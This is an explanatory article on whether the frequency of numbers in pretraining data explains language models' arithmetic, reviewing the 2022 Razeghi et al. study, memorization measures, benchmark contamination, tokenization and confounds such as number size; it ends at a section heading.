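# Does the frequency of numbers in training data explain language models' arithmetic?

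## What it means to say that a model memorized its arithmetic

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one piece at a time. Developers train it by running a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, over an enormous collection of text. The network predicts the next piece at every point, and the weights are adjusted to make the piece that actually came next slightly more probable. Nobody writes the rules of arithmetic into the program, but the resulting models can answer questions like "What is 23 times 18?", and researchers have disagreed since 2020 about how. Training may have produced some way of calculating, or the training text may have contained the answer or something close to it.

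The disagreement sharpened when Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) found, in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, that several models did better on numbers that are common in their training text than on rarer ones. Whether this shows that the models memorized their arithmetic depends on what "memorized" means and on what else might make a common number easier.

### Tokens, prompts and written steps

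A model's pretraining corpus is the text from which it learns to predict. It is called "pretraining" because developers usually train the model further afterwards, on instructions and sample answers. For a sense of scale, *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) mentions a model with 8 billion weights, about 32 gigabytes on disk, whose corpus contains 15 trillion tokens, about 7 terabytes.

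A token is the unit in which a model reads and writes. A common word is usually one token, but a number may be one or several. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, describe how GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, got its tokens from a procedure that repeatedly merges the most frequent strings in a body of text, so 710 may be one token while 711 is split into several. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are more regular, with a token for every string of one to three digits. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), newer Llama models and OpenAI's latest open models follow the same scheme, while Qwen models use one token per digit. The scheme changes the task because, as *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) points out, a model with a token for 414 has to produce the entire answer in a single pass through the network, whereas a digit-by-digit model needs only the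 first 4 in the first pass and can leave the rest to later ones.

A prompt is the text that a user gives a model to continue. A few-shot prompt includes a few solved examples before the question, which show what sort of continuation fits without changing the model's weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, typically used between 10 and 100 examples.

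A model can also write out intermediate steps before its answer, which researchers call chain of thought. *Nothing from Something* (2026) notes that these steps greatly improve performance on tasks with many stages, including arithmetic. Without them, models can do less, though still much more than GPT-3 could. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that, with no written steps, most models score above 90% on three-digit multiplication, but even the strongest still fail at five-digit multiplication. Memorization is hardest to judge in this setting because only the answer can be examined.

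### Why a held-out test does not settle it

Developers usually distinguish learning from memorization by testing a model on problems held out of its training data. This works as long as they know what is in that data, but a web-scale corpus is too big for anyone to read, and test questions end up on the web. Brown and colleagues tried to remove the overlap between GPT-3's training corpus and its tests, but a bug left part of it in, and retraining would have cost too much. So they flagged test items that shared a run of about 13 words with the corpus. In a quarter of the benchmarks, more than half of the items were flagged, although leaving those out changed most scores very little.

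That kind of filter misses reworded problems. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for reworded test problems in the published training data of the model Olmo 3. They searched 1% of the pretraining corpus and all of the later training sets, and found equivalents for every exercise in MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks, and for 76% of a set of competition problems from the site CodeForces. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. The team then trained models on data in which 4 items in 10,000 were artificial duplicates of questions from a third test. Scores rose by 10 to 11 percentage points even on questions from that test that had not been duplicated.

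Arithmetic problems are, if anything, more likely than the questions in those tests to have appeared in training data. There are only 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, and people multiply small numbers in invoices, recipes and homework. A tester who picks a two-digit problem at random therefore has little reason to assume the model hasn't seen it.

### The GPT-3 search

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on ten kinds of arithmetic problem, with 2,000 random instances of each. With few-shot prompts, the model correctly answered every two-digit addition, 80.2% of three-digit additions and 94.2% of three-digit subtractions, but about a quarter of the four-digit problems and 29.2% of two-digit multiplications.

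"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports a spot check of whether the model was repeating answers from its training data. The researchers searched that data for each three-digit problem in two forms, "NUM1 + NUM2 =" and "NUM1 plus NUM2". They found 17 of the 2,000 additions (0.8%) and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions (0.1%), and concluded that memorization could account for only a trivial fraction of the correct answers. GPT-3 also often failed to carry a 1, which they took as a sign that it was attempting the computation rather than looking up answers in a table.

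The count is good evidence against the crudest kind of copying. A score of 80.2% on 2,000 additions means about 1,604 right answers, so even if GPT-3 had copied all 17 matches, nearly 1,590 would remain unexplained. But the search was narrow. A search for "348 + 276 =" will not find "276 + 348 =", a sentence saying that 348 and 276 make 624, a table with the three figures in a column, or 624 − 276 = 348, which carries the same information. Brown and colleagues also report the check only for three-digit problems. That leaves out two-digit addition, where GPT-3 was perfect and where the corpus is most likely to hold a large share of all possible problems, as well as multiplication. Razeghi and colleagues later raised a different objection, that accuracy varies with how often single numbers appear, which a search for whole problems cannot detect.

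The missed carries don't show that the model had learned a proper method of addition. In 48 + 76, the units add to 14 and the tens column adds to 11, so losing the carry gives 114 instead of 124. A model could make that mistake knowing only the hundred sums of single digits, which it could easily have memorized. The error does suggest that the model didn't retrieve a stored "48 + 76 = 124", but it could have either slipped while using a proper method or used partial rules that never included carrying. Brown and colleagues also don't report how often the error happened.

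In at least one case, GPT-3 does appear to have repeated a memorized answer. *Exploring Generalization Ability of Pretrained Language Models on Arithmetic and Logical Reasoning* (2021) reports that it correctly answered 99999999 to 12345678 + 87654321, a sum that probably appears on many web pages. When the final 1 was removed, making the sum 12345678 + 8765432, GPT-3 again answered 99999999 instead of 21111110.

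### Three accounts of 23 × 18 = 414

The simplest account is answer recall, in which the model reproduces an answer that appeared with its problem in the training data. Models have enough room to do this for small numbers. Morris and colleagues estimate that GPT-style models can hold about 3.6 bits per weight. If that rate carries over to a model with 8 billion weights, the model can hold roughly 3.6 gigabytes, and all 10,000 products of two numbers below 100 fit into less than 20 kilobytes. The full table for five-digit numbers would take tens of gigabytes, so the model would not have room to answer every such problem by recall.

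On a second account, the model combines heuristics, partial rules that each narrow the answer without fixing it. For 23 × 18, one rule might put the product of two numbers near 20 between 400 and 450. Another might give a last digit of 4 when the numbers being multiplied end in 3 and 8, which leaves 404, 414, 424, 434 and 444. A third rule, that anything times 18 is a multiple of 9, leaves only 414. None of these rules multiplies the two numbers, and a model could learn them all without having seen this problem. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) reports similar heuristics in four models. For 226 − 68, one model has a unit that responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and makes every answer in that range more probable. Many such units together produce the answer 158. The paper concludes that the models use neither a robust algorithm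 nor memorized answers.

The third account is that the model uses a general procedure that works for all operands of a kind, even those that were rare or absent in training. To multiply 23 by 18, a person might split 18 into 10 and 8, get 230 and 184, and add them. A network could do the same or use a method that isn't taught in schools.

The accounts lead to different expectations:

| | Rare operands | A changed format | Typical errors | Training documents that matter |
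|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer recall | Failure on any problem missing from the corpus, even when both numbers are common | A drop, unless the corpus had the answer in that format too | The answer to a better-known problem that looks similar | Pages where 23, 18 and 414 occur together |
| Heuristics | A decline where few rules cover the operands | Little change if the same rules still apply | Near misses that satisfy most of the rules, such as 424 or 432 | Many pages of arithmetic with numbers of similar size or ending |
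| General procedure | Accuracy like that for common operands of the same length | Little change once the model has identified the numbers | Slips at a definite step, such as a lost carry | Pages that explain or show the method, with any numbers |

Some of these columns separate the accounts better than others. A changed format is a fairly weak test, since a model might convert "twenty-three times eighteen" into the same internal form as the digits and then recall the product. Errors can also mislead. Singh and Strouse gave GPT-3.5 long additions and found that accuracy hardly depended on the number of carries, whereas a schoolbook procedure with unreliable steps would be expected to fail more often with more carries. But when the sum had more digits than either number, the model nearly always got the first three digits right and the fourth, where the answer's second token began, wrong. Singh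 and Strouse take such regularity as a sign of a flawed underlying algorithm, but it could equally come from a set of rules that breaks down at that digit. The last column is the most direct test but takes the most work, because researchers have to estimate how much particular documents contributed, for example with influence functions, or retrain the model without them.

A model can also use different methods for different problems. GPT-3, which repeated 99999999, also solved three-digit additions that Brown and colleagues could not find in its training data. Even a single solution can mix recall and calculation, as when people multiply on paper using memorized tables. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) describes recalled facts, such as the values of square roots, as crucial parts of the worked solutions produced by Google's mathematical model Minerva,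 but finds little evidence that memorization explains the model's overall performance.

### How frequency could matter without recall

If models recall answers, frequency matters because common numbers appear in more written-out sums. But it could also matter if models use heuristics or a general procedure. Models learn heuristics from examples, and if 24 is more common than 23, training includes more examples of arithmetic with 24. Even a flawless procedure depends on accurate input, and training may leave the network with an imprecise internal representation of a rare number.

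Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) give some reason to take that last possibility seriously in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*. They studied 25 kinds of fact, such as which capital belongs to which country, in GPT-J and two OLMo models, all of which have public training data. For some relations, a single linear map (multiply by a matrix, add a vector) turns the network's internal vector for the subject, such as France, into the one for the object, Paris, and the same map works for other countries. The maps tended to work better when the subject and object occurred together more often in the corpus, with a correlation of 0.82. Good maps appeared consistently once a relation's pairs co-occurred about 1,000 times on average in the larger OLMo model, and about 2,000 times in GPT-J. Applying this to numbers is a conjecture, because the finding is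 a correlation and concerns facts that a model can only get from text. But it suggests that frequency might improve the internal representations a model works with, as well as adding to the answers it has memorized.

Evidence that frequency matters is therefore not automatically evidence that the model memorized its arithmetic. Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim, and they allow that factors they did not control for may have caused the pattern.

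### Verbatim, distributional and counterfactual memorization

The second claim can mean several things, because researchers measure memorization in different ways, as the survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) notes. The everyday sense is verbatim memorization. Under the definition in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), a model has memorized a string if it produces exactly that string when given the words that preceded it in the training data, such as "My phone number is". *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) reports that GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, produced the first 824 digits of pi when given a suitable prompt. For addition, a correct continuation doesn't prove that the model memorized the sum, because a model can give the right total for two numbers without having seen the equation, as Morris and colleagues observe.

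*Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024) measures distributional memorization as the rank correlation between the probabilities a model assigns to its outputs and the probabilities estimated from counts in the corpus. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) defines it the same way. A model can score high without copying any passage, because a high value means only that the outputs it gives higher probability also tend to be more probable according to the corpus counts.

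In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) define counterfactual memorization as a model's expected performance on an example when that example is in the training data, minus its expected performance when it is not. They estimated this by training 400 models on random quarters of each dataset. An unusual news text in capital letters scored 0.65, while templated stock-market reports with many near-copies in the data scored about 0.04. If 23 × 18 = 414 appeared on five thousand web pages, a model might know the product only by recall, yet each page would score close to zero because removing it would leave 4,999 others.

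## The 2022 study that counted numbers in the training corpus

Razeghi and colleagues needed access to a model's training data, which OpenAI had not released for GPT-3, so they used models from EleutherAI, a research group that publishes its training data along with its models. They counted how often numbers occurred in that data, asked the models thousands of short arithmetic questions, and checked whether the models were more accurate on numbers that occurred more often.

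The paper has two versions with different figures. In the preprint, the second number in each addition or multiplication runs only from 1 to 50. In the version published in December 2022, *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Numerical Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues let both numbers run from 0 to 99 and changed how they counted.

### The Pile and the models trained on it

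All the models in the study learned from the Pile, an English corpus of 825 gibibytes. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) describes the corpus's 22 sources, which include web pages, biomedical papers, books, computer code, court opinions and patents. Most numbers in such text are probably dates, quantities, page references or line numbers, and few belong to sums. But Gao and colleagues suspected that earlier models had done poorly on mathematics because their training data contained too few mathematical problems, so they added almost 8 gibibytes of these, worded as questions. The problems make up 1.24% of the training mix, so the models had seen a good deal of explicit arithmetic before testing.

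The main results concern GPT-J-6B, which has 6 billion weights. Razeghi and colleagues also tested two smaller models, GPT-Neo-1.3B and GPT-Neo-2.7B. GPT-3, by comparison, has 175 billion weights.

### How the study counted numbers

For the preprint, Razeghi and colleagues split the corpus at white space and counted every whole number of fewer than seven digits. This method is crude because a number with a full stop attached is a different string from the bare number. A sentence ending in "23." presumably added nothing to the count for 23, and neither did the unspaced "23×18=414". For the published version, they used a slightly modified word splitter from spaCy, a language-processing library, which separates punctuation from words.

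For a problem such as 23 × 18 = 414, they worked with three frequencies:

- ω(23), the number of times the operand 23 occurs anywhere in the corpus;
- ω(23, 18), the number of times the two operands occur within a window of five words;
- ω(23, 414), the number of times an operand and the answer occur within such a window.

Order makes no difference, so ω(23, 18) equals ω(18, 23). The text doesn't have to be arithmetic, so "Volunteers aged 18 to 23" adds one to the pair's count, just as "23 times 18" does. The count for operand and answer comes closest to what a model would need to recall the answer, since a page that states the product briefly has to put 23 and 414 near each other. But the two numbers can also appear close together in unrelated text, such as a bus timetable.

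### The eleven tasks

Two of the tasks were plain addition and multiplication. In another two, the sign # replaced "plus" or "times", and the model had to infer the operation from the solved examples. The remaining seven were conversions between units of time, such as hours to minutes.

In the preprint, the first operand was any number from 0 to 99 and the second any number from 1 to 50, which gives 5,000 problems for each operation. The published version has 10,000. All these operands are among the 200 most frequent numbers in the corpus. The researchers chose common numbers because they expected the models to have reliable internal representations of them. For the conversions, they used the numbers that occur most often near each unit, with 100 questions for each task except minutes to seconds, which had 79.

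Each task used a fixed wording. For multiplication, the prompt was a question such as "What is 23 times 18?", with the letter Q before it and the letter A after it, and the model had to continue with 414. In the # tasks the question became "What is 23 # 18?", and in the conversions it became "What is 24 hours in minutes?" The prompt left no room for written steps. It included 0, 2, 4, 8 or 16 solved examples from the same task before the question. Since the choice of examples can affect the result, the researchers drew them at random five times and averaged the scores.

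### From a count to a performance gap

The number 23 occurs in the Pile on the order of ten million times. In the preprint's two-example multiplication test, GPT-J answered 23 × 1, 23 × 2 and so on up to 23 × 50, with five different draws of examples, which makes about 250 answers. The share of correct ones is the accuracy for 23. The same procedure for every first operand gives 100 numbers, each with a count and an accuracy. To get the performance gap, Razeghi and colleagues sorted the numbers by count, averaged the accuracy of the ten most frequent and of the ten least frequent, and subtracted:

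Δ = Acc(most frequent 10%) − Acc(least frequent 10%)

The calculation for pairs of operands is the same, but it uses 5,000 problems instead of 100 numbers, so each tenth contains about 500 problems. In the published version, the accuracy for 23 covers every problem in which either operand is 23.

In the preprint, overall accuracy for single operands was 35.9%, and accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher on the ten most frequent numbers than on the ten least frequent. The top ten must therefore have averaged at least 77.6%, and the bottom ten at most 22.4%. For overall accuracy to be 35.9%, the middle eighty must have averaged between about 30% and 35%. That puts them at least 42 points behind the top ten and closer to the bottom ten. The top ten probably include small numbers such as 1, 2 and 10, which are also easy to multiply by.

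The performance gap compares only the most frequent tenth of the numbers with the least frequent tenth. Razeghi and colleagues chose tenths to keep the measure simple, and they also plotted accuracy over the full range of counts. Their best-known example comes from that plot. GPT-J's accuracy was more than 20 points higher for 24 than for 23, though both numbers occur on the order of ten million times. It correctly answered 432 for 24 × 18 but answered 462 for 23 × 18, which is 414. Heuristics should produce nearer misses, ones that end in 4 or are multiples of 9, and 462 is neither, but a single wrong answer is weak evidence.

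### Addition and multiplication

With two examples in the prompt, GPT-J produced these results:

| Task | Version | Accuracy (%) | Gap by operand | Gap by operand pair | Gap by operand and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | Preprint | 35.9 | 77.6 | 79.3 | 89.9 |
| Multiplication | Published | 25.5 | 69.2 | 83.9 | 87.0 |
| Addition | Preprint | 88.2 | 16.8 | 21.7 | 21.9 |
| Addition | Published | 80.6 | 29.2 | 32.1 | 44.5 |
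| Multiplication with # | Preprint | 3.1 | 14.1 | 13.7 | 14.2 |
| Multiplication with # | Published | 2.0 | 10.2 | 11.6 | 12.1 |
| Addition with # | Preprint | 7.8 | 18.1 | 25.3 | 28.3 |
| Addition with # | Published | 5.2 | 11.3 | 17.8 | 17.1 |

The lower accuracy in the published version is unsurprising, because problems with operands up to 99 are harder than those with operands up to 50. The gaps for plain addition grew and those for the # tasks shrank. The range of operands and the method of counting both changed, so it's impossible to tell from the arithmetic results how much each contributed. The central finding in both versions is that GPT-J was far better at multiplying common numbers than less common ones, with a smaller but still clear difference for addition.

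For plain arithmetic, the gap is widest when the frequency includes the answer. In the preprint's multiplication test, GPT-J's accuracy was 89.9 points higher in the tenth of cases where operand and answer occur together most often than in the tenth where they do so least often. Recalling answers would produce this pattern. But the three frequencies are related, since a common operand also tends to occur often with other numbers, and the gap for operands alone is already 77.6 points. The extra 12 points are weak evidence that the answer's presence in the corpus matters in its own right.

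With no examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 5.4% of multiplications right in the preprint, and the gap by operand was 18.0 points. The ten most frequent operands must therefore have accounted for at least a third of the correct answers. For addition, accuracy was 1.6% without examples and 88.2% with two. Two solved sums can hardly teach a model to add, so they probably showed GPT-J what kind of continuation to produce.

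### When the model has to infer the operation

GPT-J could add when the question used the word "plus", so most of its failures on "What is 23 # 18?" must come from not identifying the operation or not applying it. Razeghi and colleagues interpret the low scores the same way and suggest that the model may instead have matched patterns from its pretraining data. In the preprint's multiplication task with # and two examples, the ten most frequent operands account for at least 45% of the few correct answers, which fits that suggestion.

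They also took these results as a sign that frequency matters even in tasks that a model mostly fails. In the preprint, accuracy on addition with # rose from 7.8% with two examples to 26.2% with sixteen, and the gap by operand and answer grew from 28.3 to 49.9 points. The preprint describes this steady growth as an interesting trend. The published version omits that remark, and its figures, which come from a changed design, no longer show steady growth. Accuracy peaks at 21.8% with four examples, where the gap is 49.4 points, and falls to 15.1% with sixteen, where the gap is 23.8 points.

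### Time units

Razeghi and colleagues expected unit conversions to be easier than two-digit multiplication because each conversion always uses the same multiplier, such as 60 for hours to minutes. But the multiplier isn't in the question, so the model also has to supply it. For these tasks, the researchers counted how often a number occurs near the first unit, such as 24 near "hours", and how often the pair occurs with the multiplier or the answer.

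| Conversion | Accuracy (%), 2 examples | Gap by number and unit, preprint / published | Accuracy (%), 16 examples | Gap by number and unit, preprint / published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes to seconds | 25.5 | 62.5 / 60.0 | 58.4 | 82.7 / 87.5 |
| Hours to minutes | 19.4 | 58.0 / 62.0 | 42.8 | 80.1 / 79.0 |
| Days to hours | 12.1 | 28.9 / 26.0 | 43.3 | 62.8 / 67.7 |
| Weeks to days | 13.1 | 43.5 / 44.0 | 28.0 | 22.1 / 30.9 |
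| Months to weeks | 30.1 | 8.5 / 9.0 | 84.5 | 43.4 / 54.0 |
| Years to months | 21.8 | 58.0 / 58.0 | 56.7 | 58.7 / 58.7 |
| Decades to years | 76.5 | 38.8 / 47.4 | 100.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

The two versions give the same accuracies for the conversions, which suggests that the researchers reused GPT-J's answers and changed only the counts. Comparing the versions therefore shows how much the gap depends on the method of counting. Most gaps in the table moved by only a few points. But each tenth contains only ten of the 100 questions, and some gaps moved much further. For decades to years with two examples, the gap by number, unit and answer fell from 43.1 to 20.0 points. A difference of 10 or 20 points between two conversion tasks therefore means little, although gaps of 60 to 80 points are too large to explain this way.

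Converting decades to years is the exception to the general pattern. GPT-J scored 96.7% with four examples, 99.6% with eight and 100% with sixteen, while the gap fell from 2.9 points to zero. Razeghi and colleagues suggest that the model can generalize because the task is as simple as adding a 0 to the number, but they also allow that they may have missed the relevant frequency. No gap is possible at 100% accuracy, whatever method the model uses, but the result does show that large differences in frequency need not lead to differences in accuracy. If GPT-J learned to append a 0, it learned a general procedure, although a very short one.

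### More examples in the prompt

Razeghi and colleagues report that, with some exceptions, the gap grows as the prompt contains more examples. They see this as a further sign that patterns in the pretraining data guide the model's answers. For the conversions, they note that GPT-J improves overall, but mostly on the frequent questions.

This holds for several conversions. For months to weeks, accuracy rose from 30.1% to 84.5% between two and sixteen examples, while the gap in the preprint grew from 8.5 to 43.4 points, so accuracy on the rarest tenth stayed below 57%. For weeks to days, by contrast, the gap fell between eight and sixteen examples, from 70.6 to 22.1 points in the preprint and from 68.0 to 30.9 in the published version, while accuracy was about 28% with both.

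The results for plain arithmetic don't support the trend beyond two examples. In the preprint, the multiplication gap by operand fell from 77.6 points with two examples to 73.3 with sixteen, and the addition gap by operand stayed at about 16, though the addition gaps for pairs and for operand and answer grew. In the published version, every gap for plain addition and multiplication was smaller with sixteen examples than with two. The addition gap by operand and answer fell from 44.5 to 22.4 points, while accuracy rose slightly, from 80.6% to 83.9%.

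In plain arithmetic, the accuracy gap between frequent and rare numbers grows consistently only from no examples to two, where GPT-J goes from failing almost every question to answering many correctly. With no examples, it gets 1.6% of additions right, which leaves little room for a gap. The gap could grow because examples steer the model towards patterns from its corpus, as Razeghi and colleagues suggest, or only because examples show the model what to do and so reveal differences between numbers that were already there.

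### Larger models

The smaller GPT-Neo models were less accurate than GPT-J, and most of their correct answers involved frequent numbers. Razeghi and colleagues conclude that small models also rely on their pretraining data, "although to a much lower extent than the larger ones". These statements can both be true, because a model that solves only a few easy problems with frequent numbers still has a small gap in accuracy between frequent and rare numbers.

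These three models don't make a clean comparison of size, because they also differ in how their developers built and trained them. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, removed that problem by training a family of models, from 70 million to 12 billion weights, on the same data in the same order. They repeated the addition and multiplication tests with the preprint's operands, using models trained on a version of the Pile without duplicate documents. They also saved copies of each model during training and counted only the text that each copy had seen so far. With four examples in the prompt, the multiplication gaps by operand were:

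| Training steps | 160 million weights | 1 billion | 2.8 billion | 12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| 65,000 | 4.0 | 12.8 | 34.4 | 47.0 |
| 143,000 (end) | 8.6 | 12.8 | 66.0 | 75.6 |

The final 75.6 points for the largest model are close to the 70.8 that Razeghi and colleagues found for GPT-J with four examples in the preprint. This is good evidence that the result was not peculiar to one model, though the corpus was nearly the same. Biderman and colleagues describe the correlation as emerging in larger models. Models with fewer than a billion weights did badly at any frequency, even with sixteen examples.

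The gap need not keep growing as models improve. In this range, the larger models had learned to multiply the more frequent numbers but not yet the rest. A model that also learns the rest will have a smaller gap, as GPT-J did when converting decades to years. Most models in 2026 can multiply three-digit numbers without written steps, so the gap of 77.6 points on two-digit problems applies to the models of 2022 rather than to current ones.

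### Removing the problems GPT-J had probably memorized

The published version also tests whether recalling answers explains the effect. Razeghi and colleagues counted how often all three numbers in a problem, such as 23, 18 and 414, occur together, and found that accuracy rises with that count too. They then removed the triples with the highest average accuracy, above 85%, which they thought GPT-J had most likely memorized. Accuracy on the remaining problems still depended strongly on the frequency of single operands and of pairs, so they conclude that memorization alone does not explain the effect.

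The test is too weak to establish this. A model can also get problems right by calculating, so high accuracy doesn't distinguish recall from calculation. A model may also recall an answer with some prompts but not with others. If GPT-J recalled a product in only three of the five draws, the problem would have an accuracy of 60% and stay in the test. The result does show that the correlation doesn't come entirely from a small set of problems that GPT-J almost always gets right.

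Elsewhere in the same paper, however, the researchers say that memorization may be a plausible explanation of the frequency effects. They cite Zhang and colleagues, who found that memorized training examples tend to strongly influence a model's predictions for similar test examples. On that view, GPT-J might answer 23 × 18 by drawing on similar problems it had memorized, without having memorized 23 × 18 itself.

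### Limits and recommendations

The preprint's introduction says that a correlation with the counts of single numbers "should not happen if the model is performing reasoning". The published version drops this sentence but keeps the milder claim that a model with proper arithmetic skills should do about equally well on 23 and 24. Neither version makes a causal claim. Number size, the way a model splits numbers into tokens and the limits of the accuracy scale could all contribute to the accuracy gap, and later results from influence functions suggest that recall of particular sums is not the explanation.

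To identify causes, Razeghi and colleagues recommend causal inference methods and interventions during training. Biderman and colleagues used such an intervention to study gender bias. They repeated the last 7% of their models' training on the same text, but with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. The models then made fewer stereotyped guesses about which occupation a pronoun referred to. Neither team tried the equivalent for arithmetic, which would be to make 23 more common in the remaining text and see whether multiplication by 23 improves.

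The study is also limited because even its least frequent operands occur millions of times. It therefore compares common numbers with extremely common ones, and provides no direct evidence about numbers that a model has hardly seen.

The published version discusses the objection that GPT-J might multiply soundly but fail to recognize less common numbers. Razeghi and colleagues reply that recognizing numbers is part of numerical reasoning, so a model that can't do it lacks the skill. They also doubt that recognition is the problem, because the numbers occur millions of times in the training data. The second reply is stronger, since millions of occurrences should be plenty if numbers are anything like the facts that Merullo and colleagues studied, for which one or two thousand co-occurrences sufficed. The first reply shows that such a model would be unreliable, but not that it memorized its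 answers, because a model that misreads a number and then calculates correctly isn't reciting anything.

The study mainly recommends that evaluations of reasoning take the pretraining corpus into account, and that nobody claim reasoning before showing that the result is robust to differences in frequency. The preprint suggests reporting the performance gap alongside accuracy, perhaps only for terms above some minimum count. This requires a public corpus and a lot of computing. To reduce the computing needed, *Snoopy* (Razeghi, Mekala and colleagues, 2022) introduced an online tool with ready-made counts for the Pile and the results of EleutherAI's models on more than 20 benchmarks, including language tests that involve no arithmetic. The tool cannot help with a model whose developer keeps the corpus private. Researchers still treat frequency as something to control for. For example, *Technical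 Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) lists it with tokenization among the effects that can distort comparisons of numerical answers.

Razeghi and colleagues consider reasoning an ill-defined term, but they suggest that a gap of zero may be necessary for it, though probably not enough to show it. A gap of zero is clearly not enough, because a model that had memorized all 5,000 products in the preprint's test would score 100% with no gap. That it is necessary is more doubtful, because a model could use a general procedure and still make more errors when applying it to less familiar numbers. People who know how to multiply also make more mistakes with 7 × 8 than with 5 × 5.

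## Other explanations of the correlation: number size, tokenization and score ceilings

Razeghi and colleagues presented their result as a correlation, but later writers often treat frequency as a cause. The review *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the skew of training text towards small and round numbers as a structural cause of models' weakness with numbers, and cites evidence that accuracy correlates with operand frequency. This correlation alone doesn't show that frequency is the cause, because the numbers people write most often are also easier to calculate with, and the size of a performance gap depends partly on the model's overall accuracy.

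### Common numbers are easier numbers

Pajot, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2025), in *The compositional nature of number concepts*, counted the number words from 1 to 99 in Google's collection of scanned books, in six languages. Frequency falls roughly with the square of the number, so a number twice as large occurs about a quarter as often. In English, size alone accounts for 82% of the variance in log frequency. Among numbers of similar size, multiples of 10 occur more often than others, as do multiples of 5, 3 and 2 to a lesser degree. Numerals such as 24 follow almost the same pattern as number words. Woodin, Winter and colleagues (2023), in *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English*, also found that small and round numbers dominate among 1.7 million numbers in the British National Corpus, which contains 100 million words of speech and writing.

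GPT-J was trained on a different body of text, the Pile, which probably follows the same pattern. If so, the ten most frequent numbers below 100 are mostly single digits, perhaps with 10 and 20 among them, and the ten least frequent are mostly large numbers that aren't round. The performance gap between frequent and rare operands would then largely be a gap between problems like 7 × 18 and problems like 83 × 18. In long multiplication, the first takes one row, while the second takes two rows and an addition. A model that multiplied by a general procedure, with a small chance of error at each step, would do better on the first kind even if it had seen all the numbers equally often.

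*AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested leading models of 2025 on addition and found that all of them did poorly as the numbers got longer. One common error was a wrong carry in a borderline column, where the digits add up to 9 or 10. These errors behaved much as if each borderline column failed independently with some probability p, so that a sum with n such columns is correct with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 2%, a sum with 10 borderline columns would be correct 82% of the time, and one with 50 only 36% of the time. Longer numbers have more of these columns, so the formula predicts lower accuracy on them regardless of how often they appear in training data.

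Some numbers may even be more frequent because they are easier. Woodin and colleagues mention that people may talk about small numbers more because those numbers are easier to process mentally. People also choose units that keep numbers small, for example by saying "10 minutes" instead of "600 seconds".

### 24 against 23

Number size can't explain the result of the best-known comparison in the 2022 study. GPT-J was more than 20 points more accurate with 24 than with 23, even though 24 is slightly larger and so should be slightly harder.

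Divisors might explain the correlation. The number 24 is divisible by 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 12. To work out 24 × 18, a person can double 18 three times and then triple the result (36, 72, 144, 432), but 23 is prime, so multiplying by it can't be split into smaller multiplications. Heuristics about endings also rule out more wrong answers for 24. The last two digits of any multiple of 24 form a multiple of 4, which leaves 25 possible endings, while a multiple of 23 can have any of 100.

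There is some evidence that models pick up regularities of this kind. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave 16,991 multiplications to several small models. When small Qwen models got one of the lower digits wrong, the wrong digit usually had the same parity (odd or even) as the right one. If a model keeps track of parity, multiplying by 24 should take slightly less work than multiplying by 23, because the product is even whatever the other operand is, while with 23 the parity depends on the other operand. This is a reason to expect even operands to be easier, but it doesn't show how much easier.

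Having many divisors also makes a number more common. Pajot and colleagues found 24 more frequent than 26, and 36 more frequent than 34, in all six languages. The words in the names can't explain both results, because the more common number ends in "four" in the first pair and "six" in the second. So comparing 24 with 23 removes most of the difference in size but doesn't separate the effect of frequency from that of divisibility.

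### A large gap with no effect of frequency

An invented example shows how large a gap size could produce by itself. Suppose that a model's accuracy with operand x is 1 − x/100, for x from 1 to 100. It gets 99% of problems right when x is 1, 77% when x is 23 and none when x is 100. Frequency plays no part in the formula. Suppose also that frequency falls steadily with size. The most frequent tenth then consists of the numbers 1 to 10, which average 5.5, and the least frequent tenth of the numbers 91 to 100, which average 95.5:

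Acc(most frequent 10%) = 1 − 5.5/100 = 94.5%

Acc(least frequent 10%) = 1 − 95.5/100 = 4.5%

Δ = 94.5 − 4.5 = 90 points

This gap is wider than any the 2022 study found for single operands, and in a plot of the two, accuracy would always rise with frequency. Yet adding a billion mentions of 95 to the corpus would not improve the model's multiplication by 95.

A variant of the example also reproduces the 2022 finding that the gap is wider for pairs of operands than for single operands. If accuracy on x × y is 1 − (x + y)/200, and two numbers occur together less often the larger their sum, the gap by single operand is 45 points, because each number's score averages over easy and hard partners. When all 10,000 pairs are sorted by co-occurrence frequency, the top tenth consists of pairs of small numbers, and the gap grows to about 70 points. The wider gap for pairs therefore doesn't provide separate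 evidence that co-occurrence in the corpus matters.

GPT-J's actual scores don't fall in a straight line as numbers get larger, and we don't know how much of its accuracy gap between common and rare numbers comes from number size. But number size could explain a gap as large as 70 or 80 points.

### The problem-size effect in people

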